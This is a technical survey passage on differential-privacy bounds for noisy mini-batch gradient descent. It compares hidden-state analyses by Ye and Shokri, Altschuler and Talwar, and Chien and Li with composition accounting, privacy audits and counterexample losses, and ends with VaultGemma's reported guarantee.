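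The amount added by the last visit to a record depends on which batch the record is in. A record in the final batch gets no noise after its own update, so the last visit adds the full 0.05. For a record in the first batch, it adds 0.0012. The limits for a fixed order are therefore 0.058 for the final batch and 0.0093 for the first. Composing the bound of Balle and colleagues over epochs adds about 0.0014 per epoch for a record in the first batch, and this total exceeds the new bound at the seventh epoch.

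### Random batch order

When the algorithm shuffles the data, the final parameters follow a mixture distribution, with one component for every way of forming the batches. Lemma 4.1 bounds the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights $p_i$:

$$e^{(\alpha-1)R_\alpha\left(\sum_i p_i\mu_i\,\|\,\sum_i p_i\nu_i\right)}\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\,e^{(\alpha-1)R_\alpha(\mu_i\|\nu_i)}.$$

So we can prove a bound for each fixed order and then average, as long as we average the exponentials of the losses rather than the losses themselves. The differing record is equally likely to land in any of the $m$ batches. The contribution of its last use ranges from 0.0012 to 0.05 depending on the batch, and averaging this way gives 0.0074.

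Theorem 4.2 puts the pieces together. Let $h$ be $m/2$ rounded down, and let

$$\varepsilon_j=\frac{\alpha\eta S_g^2}{4\sigma^2b^2}\cdot\frac{\rho^{\,j-1}}{1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{\,j-1}}$$

be the loss from one visit to the record, measured $j$ updates later if one counts the visit itself. For a $\lambda$-strongly convex, $\beta$-smooth loss, at least two batches and $\eta<2/(\lambda+\beta)$, the Rényi privacy loss after $K$ epochs is at most

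$$\varepsilon_h\cdot\frac{1-\rho^{(K-1)(m-h)}}{1-\rho^{\,m-h}}\;+\;\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_j}\right).$$

The left-hand term is the privacy loss that remains from the first $K-1$ epochs, and it is the only part that grows with $K$. The logarithm is the privacy loss from the final epoch, averaged over the record's position. If an epoch shrinks distances only moderately, the left-hand term levels off near $\alpha S_g^2/(2\lambda\sigma^2n^2)$, half the limit in Corollary 1. This value does not depend on the batch size, so it avoids the $b^2$ that made the bound in Theorem 2.1 so weak.

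### A concurrent proof and its flaw

About six weeks before Ye and Shokri's first version, Ryffel, Bach and Pointcheval (2022) had announced a bound that levels off for mini-batch training, in *Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. (Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is another name for noisy mini-batch gradient descent.) Their formula closely resembles Theorem 2.1 but has $n^2$ in place of $b^2$.

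Ye and Shokri traced the difference to a mistake about mixtures. The proof uses the log-Sobolev constant that Chourasia and colleagues had established for full-batch training. That constant also holds for mini-batch training if the sequence of batches is fixed, but the proof applies it to the mixture over all sequences. A mixture generally has a different constant from its components. The best known estimate of the mixture's constant depends on the greatest distance between any two components, and using it would make the bound much larger. Theorem 4.2 avoids the problem because its proof uses the log-Sobolev inequality only for fixed batches and averages afterwards.

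High orders $\alpha$ give a reason to doubt the limit with $n^2$ in it, as well as this proof of it. These orders put most weight on rare outputs, including those from runs in which the record happened to be in almost every batch. In such a run, the record's influence depends on $b$. For the squared-distance loss with a freshly drawn batch at every update, the true privacy loss at very high $\alpha$ exceeds $\alpha S_g^2/(\lambda\sigma^2n^2)$ once $n$ is more than about three times $b$.

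Ryffel and colleagues do not seem to have corrected their paper. The public listing dates its last revision to 5 February 2022, before the criticism, and the updated text of *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) cites it as unpublished. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, by Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), gives bounds for the same kind of algorithm that do not grow with the number of steps. It uses a different tool, Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probabilities of whole random paths.

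### Where the lines cross

The table gives the three bounds for the running example, calculated from the formulas. The composition bound uses Ye and Shokri's approximation, $b/n$ times the privacy loss from one visit, or $0.04\times0.05=0.002$ per epoch.

| Epochs | Composition | Theorem 2.1 | Theorem 4.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0995 | 0.0074 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.4877 | 0.0145 |
| 7 | 0.0140 | 0.6761 | 0.0151 |
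| 8 | 0.0160 | 0.7688 | 0.0153 |
| 25 | 0.0500 | 2.2120 | 0.0155 |
| 75 | 0.1500 | 5.2763 | 0.0155 |

Theorem 4.2 starts at nearly four times the composition bound and falls below it at the eighth epoch. By epoch 75 it is almost ten times lower. (The proof actually yields an extra factor of $\rho^{\,m-h}$ in the left-hand term, which the theorem as stated leaves out. With that factor the limit would be 0.0122 and the lines would cross at the sixth epoch.)

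Ye and Shokri also guarantee in general that their bound is the smaller one after $\frac{1}{\lambda\eta}+\frac nb$ epochs. In the example this is $50+25=75$ epochs, about nine times the actual crossover. Their appendix derives the guarantee by replacing $\varepsilon_h$ with the full privacy loss of a visit, which is larger by a factor of roughly $m/2$. A closer rule of thumb is that the left-hand term levels off at the privacy loss that composition gives for $2/(\lambda\eta)$ *updates*. In the example this is 100 updates, or four epochs.

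The difference matters for larger problems. With 60,000 records in batches of 600, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.001$, the general guarantee applies only after 10,100 epochs, too many to be practical. A direct calculation from Theorem 4.2, with $\alpha=10$ and noise at 20 times the clipping threshold, as in the example, shows the new bound beating the old one after roughly 170 epochs. That is still a long run, and the noise is heavy.

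Before the two bounds cross, composition gives the smaller one, so keeping the intermediate models secret doesn't improve the calculated privacy guarantee. This explains the paper's title, *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*. An engineer can keep using composition if the model converges in a few epochs, but can benefit from the new analysis if it needs hundreds.

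Theorem 4.3 covers a different way of forming batches, in which every update draws $b$ records afresh without replacement. It has no closed formula. One starts with $S=1$ and at every update replaces $S$ by

$$\frac bn\,e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha\eta S_g^2/(4\sigma^2b^2)}\,S+\left(1-\frac bn\right)S^{\rho},$$

and the privacy loss is at most $\frac{\log S}{\alpha-1}$. The record is in the batch with probability $b/n$, in which case the loss grows, and otherwise it shrinks. In the example this bound levels off at 0.067, more than four times the limit for shuffled batches, and crosses the composition line only at about epoch 34. Ye and Shokri think it can be improved, since for a single update the known amplification from sampling is of order $(b/n)^2$ and theirs is only of order $b/n$.

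### Is composition the right baseline for shuffled batches?

The composition figures above assume that DP-SGD draws records independently (Poisson sampling), whereas Theorem 4.2 applies to shuffled batches. The two lines in the comparison therefore describe slightly different algorithms.

Ye and Shokri knew this but considered the Poisson figure a reasonable baseline. They pointed out that privacy libraries apply the Poisson formula to shuffled batches anyway, and that Vitaly Feldman, Audra McMillan and Kunal Talwar had proved a bound of the same order for shuffling. In 2024 Lynn Chua and colleagues showed that the Poisson figure can understate the privacy loss of shuffled training.

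This affects only the composition bound, because Theorem 4.2 has its own proof for shuffled batches and does not use the Poisson formula. If the composition line is too low, the true crossing comes before the eighth epoch, and the comparison understates the new bound's advantage. One reason to expect this is that the algorithm shuffles only once, so an attacker who sees every model can observe the same batches in each epoch and gradually work out which one contains the record. If composition assumed no privacy benefit from shuffling, its bound would grow by 0.05 per epoch, and the bound from Theorem 4.2 would be smaller from the start.

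If training actually uses Poisson sampling, the low composition line is correct, and Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 do not apply because both assume fixed-size batches.

### Logistic regression, and the experiments

To use the theorem on real data, one needs a model whose loss satisfies its conditions. Ye and Shokri built one from logistic regression, a linear classifier, with three modifications:

- A penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ on the weights makes the loss $\lambda$-strongly convex.
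- Scaling down any feature vector longer than $L$ makes the unpenalised loss $\frac{L^2+1}{2}$-smooth.
- Clipping each record's gradient to length $S_g/2$ limits the gradient sensitivity to $S_g$.

Feature scaling, which is not part of ordinary DP-SGD, already limits the sensitivity to $2\sqrt{2(L^2+1)}$, but this limit grows with $L$ and would require too much noise, so Ye and Shokri also clip the gradients. They clip only the unpenalised gradient. The penalty contributes $\lambda\theta$, which is the same for every record and so carries no information about any of them, and leaving it unclipped preserves the strong convexity. In DP-SGD's terms, with noise of $\sigma_{\text{mul}}$ times the clipping threshold, one visit to a record incurs a privacy loss of $2\alpha/\sigma_{\text{mul}}^2$.

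A larger penalty $\lambda$ makes the bound level off sooner and at a lower value, but it also pulls the weights towards zero, whether or not that suits the data.

The first version of the paper, from March 2022, tested the analysis on three standard sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of objects and animals). Ye and Shokri fixed a privacy budget and compared the test accuracy they could reach using the hidden-state bound with what they could reach using composition. They first trained regularised logistic regression on ScatterNet features, which are computed from the image by fixed filters that need no training. This task converges slowly and needs many epochs, and the hidden-state bound allowed much higher test accuracy. They also privately fine-tuned models pre-trained on other data. Fine-tuning converged within a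 few epochs, and the hidden-state bound brought no improvement.

Both results agree with the crossover calculation. If the privacy budget for composition was computed with the Poisson formula while the batches were shuffled, the results also favour composition in one respect, because its runs had less noise than their stated budget required. The published version of the paper omits the experiments.

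Even the slow task was convex. Ye and Shokri listed handling weaker conditions on the loss as an important open problem, and noted that Altschuler and Talwar had not needed *strong* convexity when parameters were confined to a bounded region.

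## 2022 to 2026: does the result extend to neural networks?

Neither the 2021 theorem nor the 2022 one covers the non-convex losses of neural networks. Since 2022, some researchers have weakened the assumptions, while others have constructed loss functions for which hiding the intermediate models gives no protection.

### Convexity in a bounded region

Altschuler and Talwar's theorem requires the loss to be convex and smooth, and the parameters to be projected onto a set of diameter $W$ after every step. The full-batch case is enough to explain the argument. Let $G$ be the largest gradient length of any record and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise that each step adds to the parameters.

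Look only at the last $m$ steps. Whatever happened earlier, the two runs are at most $W$ apart when these steps begin. Now split the noise of each step into two independent parts of equal variance. One part hides the differing record's gradients during the last $m$ steps, and composition bounds the cost of this by $4\alpha\eta^2G^2m/(n^2s^2)$. The other part hides the gap at the start, and amplification by iteration bounds that cost by $\alpha W^2/(ms^2)$. Taking more steps raises the first cost and lowers the second. The total is smallest at $m=nW/(2\eta G)$, where it equals

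$$\frac{4\alpha\eta GW}{n s^2}.$$

The total number of steps does not appear in the bound. With $W=G=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and 1,000 records, $m$ is 5,000, and composition gives the smaller bound until step 20,000. Altschuler and Talwar proved a bound of the same kind for mini-batches and showed that no general bound for these losses can be lower by more than a constant factor.

The bound on the second cost fails for neural networks, because without convexity a gradient step can push two models apart.

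In 2023, Ye, Shokri and co-authors studied wide networks in *Initialization Matters*. They bounded the KL divergence, an average-case measure weaker than differential privacy, and found that the bound depends mainly on the size of the gradients during training. For linearised networks, extra depth improves the bound under some random initialisations and worsens it under others.

### A loss that stores its own history

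In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) showed that no hidden-state theorem can improve on composition for every loss function. In the paper's counterexample, the single number released at the end contains everything an attacker could have learned from the full history.

Suppose first that the attacker does see every step. Each step reveals a fresh value $v$, which is pure noise if the record is not in the batch and noise plus 1 if it is. With sampling probability $q$, the evidence from that step is

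$$\ell(v)=\log\left(1-q+q\,\frac{p_1(v)}{p_0(v)}\right),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the densities of $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and $N(1,\sigma^2)$. The best possible test adds up these scores and compares the sum with a threshold. Since each score depends only on its own step, a running total is all the attacker needs. Annamalai designed a loss whose gradient keeps this total inside the model's single parameter:

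1. Split the parameter into a multiple of ten, which holds the running total, and a remainder $v$, which is the newest noisy value.
2. Compute $\ell(v)$, round it up to two decimal places and multiply it by 1,000.
3. Add the result to the parameter and subtract $v$, which clears the low digits for the next noisy value.

For example, with $q=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, a parameter of 371.8 combines a total so far of 370, which represents a score of 0.37, with a newest value of 1.8. The score for 1.8 rounds up to 0.24, so the parameter moves to 610 plus fresh noise, and plus 1 if the next batch contains the record. After the last step, the attacker uses the same rule to score the final value.

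Clipping does not prevent this. It limits each record's contribution to 1, and the step needs a shift of several hundred, but the loss divides that shift among all the records in the batch, so each record's share stays within the limit. Annamalai's dataset consists of ten billion zeros, and its neighbour has one extra record with the value 1.

To check the construction, Annamalai ran DP-SGD 5,000 times on each dataset and measured how well the final parameter alone identified which dataset had been used. The two settings were $q=0.1$ with 100 steps and $q=0.01$ with 1,024 steps. At theoretical $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the measured $\varepsilon$ matched the composition bound. Some estimates were slightly above the bound because Annamalai did not subtract a margin for sampling error.

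This settles the question for arbitrary losses, but Annamalai leaves it open for ordinary ones, which might have some property that lets hiding the intermediate models improve privacy.

### Crafted gradients on real networks

Auditors of real networks had usually planted a mislabelled training example and checked the final model's loss on it. The $\varepsilon$ they measured was far below the composition bound, which could mean that the final model leaks less than the bound allows or that the attack was weak.

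Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) used a stronger attack in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their attacker chooses the gradients the planted record contributes, but must fix them before training and sees only the final model. The attacker puts the full permitted length $C$ into one coordinate, then checks the final model for the accumulated shift in that coordinate. The attacker also knows the batches, so subsampling gives no protection and any gap must come from hiding the intermediate models.

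The main tests used CIFAR-10 with two image networks, one with 62,006 parameters and one with about 11 million. Batches had 128 records, the noise multiplier was 4 and $\delta$ was $10^{-5}$. Each audit used 5,000 trained models. Every schedule inserted the crafted gradient 250 times: at each of 250 steps, at every fifth of 1,250 steps, or at every 25th of 6,250 steps. Composition gives the same $\varepsilon$ for all three schedules, about 24 when calculated from these settings.

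When the gradient entered at every step, the measured $\varepsilon$ matched the composition bound on both networks. A randomly chosen coordinate sufficed because the ordinary gradients were spread over so many parameters that they barely disturbed any one of them. In a network with only 68 parameters, they did disturb a random coordinate, so the attacker first had to simulate training to find one that they barely affected. Hiding the intermediate models therefore gave no privacy benefit here, as with the linear loss for which the composition bound is exact.

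With four or 24 ordinary steps between insertions, the audit's $\varepsilon$ no longer reached the composition bound, and the gap was larger at the longer interval. Accumulated noise can explain such a drop. If the ordinary steps only added noise, the attacker could reach an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.6 with insertions at every fifth step and 3.3 at every 25th, according to the Gaussian formula. But ordinary gradients can also change in response to the planted one, and the composition bound has to cover that.

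Cebere and colleagues designed a one-parameter loss landscape to test how much later training steps could amplify a record's early effect. The record is used only at the first step. After that, the landscape pushes the parameter one way if it is above a threshold and the other way if it is below, so a small initial difference can decide the direction of every later push. Over 25 steps, the privacy loss measured by this attack matched the composition bound at every noise level tested when the batch size was 16 or more. It fell short of the bound with smaller batches, which suggests that hiding the intermediate models helps there. The measured privacy loss still settled at a constant, whereas for convex losses the effect of a record used once, early in training, fades towards zero.

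### Linear losses as a yardstick

Crafted gradients work best when they stay constant and the other records do not interfere. Both conditions hold when the loss function is linear, and the privacy loss can then be computed exactly. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025) proposed using that value to estimate the privacy loss of neural networks.

Under a linear loss the final model is just a sum of gradients and noise. After $T$ steps with sampling probability $q$ and noise multiplier $\sigma$, the attacker has to tell apart

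$$N(0,\sigma^2T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Binomial}(T,q)+N(0,\sigma^2T).$$

The binomial variable counts how often the record entered a batch. When $q=1$, the count is always $T$, and the result equals the one from composition. When $q$ is small, the attacker sees only the total count with the total noise added, and $\varepsilon$ is often much lower than composition gives.

Steinke and colleagues compared this estimate with audits of an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and of Google's language model Gemma 2 fine-tuned on a dataset of conversations. For CIFAR-10 they trained 512 models with the planted record and 512 without it.

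| Task | Batch size | Composition $\varepsilon$ | Linear-loss $\varepsilon$ | Audited $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Model quality, the linear estimate and the audit results hardly changed with batch size, while the composition bound more than tripled for Gemma 2. Steinke and colleagues therefore question the usual advice to train privately with very large batches. Their inference depends on the linear estimate being right, because an audit gives only a lower limit. The true privacy loss of these models could lie anywhere between the last column and the composition column.

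In one test the audit did come close to the linear figure. But training in that test was linear, because all the other records had zero gradients and the planted gradient was constant. The agreement therefore confirms the calculation but provides little evidence about neural networks.

The estimate can also be too low. Adding a quadratic penalty to a linear loss raised the true $\varepsilon$ from 2.222 to at least 2.274 in one three-step example, and across a wider range of settings the excess was at most about 3%. Steinke and colleagues produced much larger failures with a penalty that copies each noisy value into a new coordinate and magnifies it, so that later noise cannot hide it. The final model then contains the whole history, as in Annamalai's example, and the composition bound is nearly exact. They achieved the same effect without a penalty by choosing the other training records maliciously.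 They regard these cases as highly artificial, but the cases show that the linear estimate is not a guarantee.

### A proved limit without convexity

Chien and Li (2025), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved a bound that levels off for non-convex losses. Like Altschuler and Talwar, they confine the parameters to a set of diameter $W$. Instead of convexity, they require the gradient to be Hölder continuous, which means that for some $H$ and some exponent $p$ between 0 and 1,

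$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|\le H\,\|x-y\|^{p}.$$

When $p=1$, this is ordinary smoothness with $H=\beta$. A smaller $p$ lets the gradient change more sharply over short distances, though the gradient must remain continuous.

The proof again looks at the last $m$ steps and divides their noise between two tasks. The difference is that a step may now stretch the gap between two runs, by a factor of up to $c=1+\eta\beta$ if the loss is smooth. Chien and Li choose how much of the gap each step should hide, and the cost of hiding a gap of $W$ is then at least

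$$\frac{\alpha W^2}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{c^{-2}+c^{-4}+\dots+c^{-2m}} .$$

In the convex case, $c=1$, so the sum equals $m$ and the bound falls towards zero as $m$ grows. When $c>1$, the sum never exceeds $1/(c^2-1)$, so for long training the bound stays above $\alpha W^2(c^2-1)/(2s^2)$, however many records the dataset has.

A cruder alternative, called output perturbation, uses only the noise of the last step. Two models in the set are at most $W$ apart, so that noise alone limits the privacy loss to $\alpha W^2/(2s^2)$ for any loss function. The new limit can be smaller than this only if $c^2<2$, which means $\eta\beta$ must be below about 0.41.

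Chien and Li's main illustration uses five records, $\eta=0.1$, $\beta=W=s=1$ and gradients of length at most 2. The non-convex bound is about $0.28\alpha$, below the $0.5\alpha$ from output perturbation. With convexity as well, the limit is $0.16\alpha$.

In 2023, Shahab Asoodeh and Mario Diaz had already proved a privacy bound without assuming convexity, also for a bounded set. According to Chien and Li, their bound relies on random mini-batches and is no better than the output perturbation bound for full batches. In 2024, Weiwei Kong and Mónica Ribero proved another bound that doesn't require convexity, for batches in a fixed cyclic order. Chien and Li calculate that this bound is always higher than the one from output perturbation, but Kong and Ribero also proved a fact about clipped gradient steps that could improve later bounds.

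### Why this does not contradict the counterexample

Annamalai's loss violates both of Chien and Li's assumptions. The loss recovers the running total by rounding the parameter to the nearest multiple of ten, so 374.9 becomes 370 and 375.1 becomes 380. The gradient jumps between these two parameter values, so no finite $H$ satisfies the Hölder condition. The construction also conflicts with the assumption of a bounded set, which would limit how large the total can grow.

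One could replace each jump with a steep slope in a place where the parameter rarely lands, and choose a bounded set large enough for the whole run. The theorem would then apply, but $H$ and $W$ would be so large that its bound would be far above the composition bound. Even when a loss meets the assumptions, the final model can therefore leak almost as much as the full training history over any practical number of steps if these constants are large compared with the noise.

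These limits are much too large for neural networks. The smaller CIFAR-10 network in the audits by Cebere and colleagues uses a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 128, a noise multiplier of 4 and a clipping threshold of 1, so each step adds noise of standard deviation $0.01\times4/128\approx0.0003$ to every parameter. Under the generous assumptions that all 62,006 parameters together stay in a set of diameter 1 and that $\beta=1$, the formula above, which also applies to Chien and Li's mini-batch theorems, gives a limit of more than $100{,}000\,\alpha$. Under composition, each use of a record adds $\alpha/8$ to the bound even without subsampling amplification, so the record would have to enter more than 800,000 batches before composition gave a bound that high.

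It is also unclear whether real networks satisfy the condition. The common ReLU activation has a kink, which can make the gradient jump. Chien and Li estimated Hölder constants for a small two-layer network on the Iris flower dataset by sampling points near the training path, but only as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that treating all the weights as one vector makes the constants large, and suggest analysing each layer separately.

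### Newer proofs and current accounting

Later hidden-state proofs have mostly extended the method to other algorithms. In 2025 Chien, Wei-Ning Chen and Li proved a bound that levels off for zeroth-order training, which saves memory when fine-tuning language models by estimating gradients from loss values alone. The bound still requires a smooth loss. For least squares, Gavin Brown and colleagues worked out the distribution of the noisy models explicitly in 2024, but they counted the privacy loss step by step.

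In *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, Watkins and Arora (2026) add noise only once, as a random linear term in the loss, and then run ordinary gradient descent. As training continues, their privacy bound for the released model approaches the bound for the exact minimiser. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks either.

Practical accounting still uses composition. Steinke and colleagues call it "the state of the art in practice" and compute their composition figures with Google's open-source accounting library. Opacus, the PyTorch library Cebere and colleagues used to train their networks, also adds up the privacy loss over all steps.

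Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD and released it in 2025. Its reported guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google released only the final weights, but the guarantee would still hold if it had published the model after every step.
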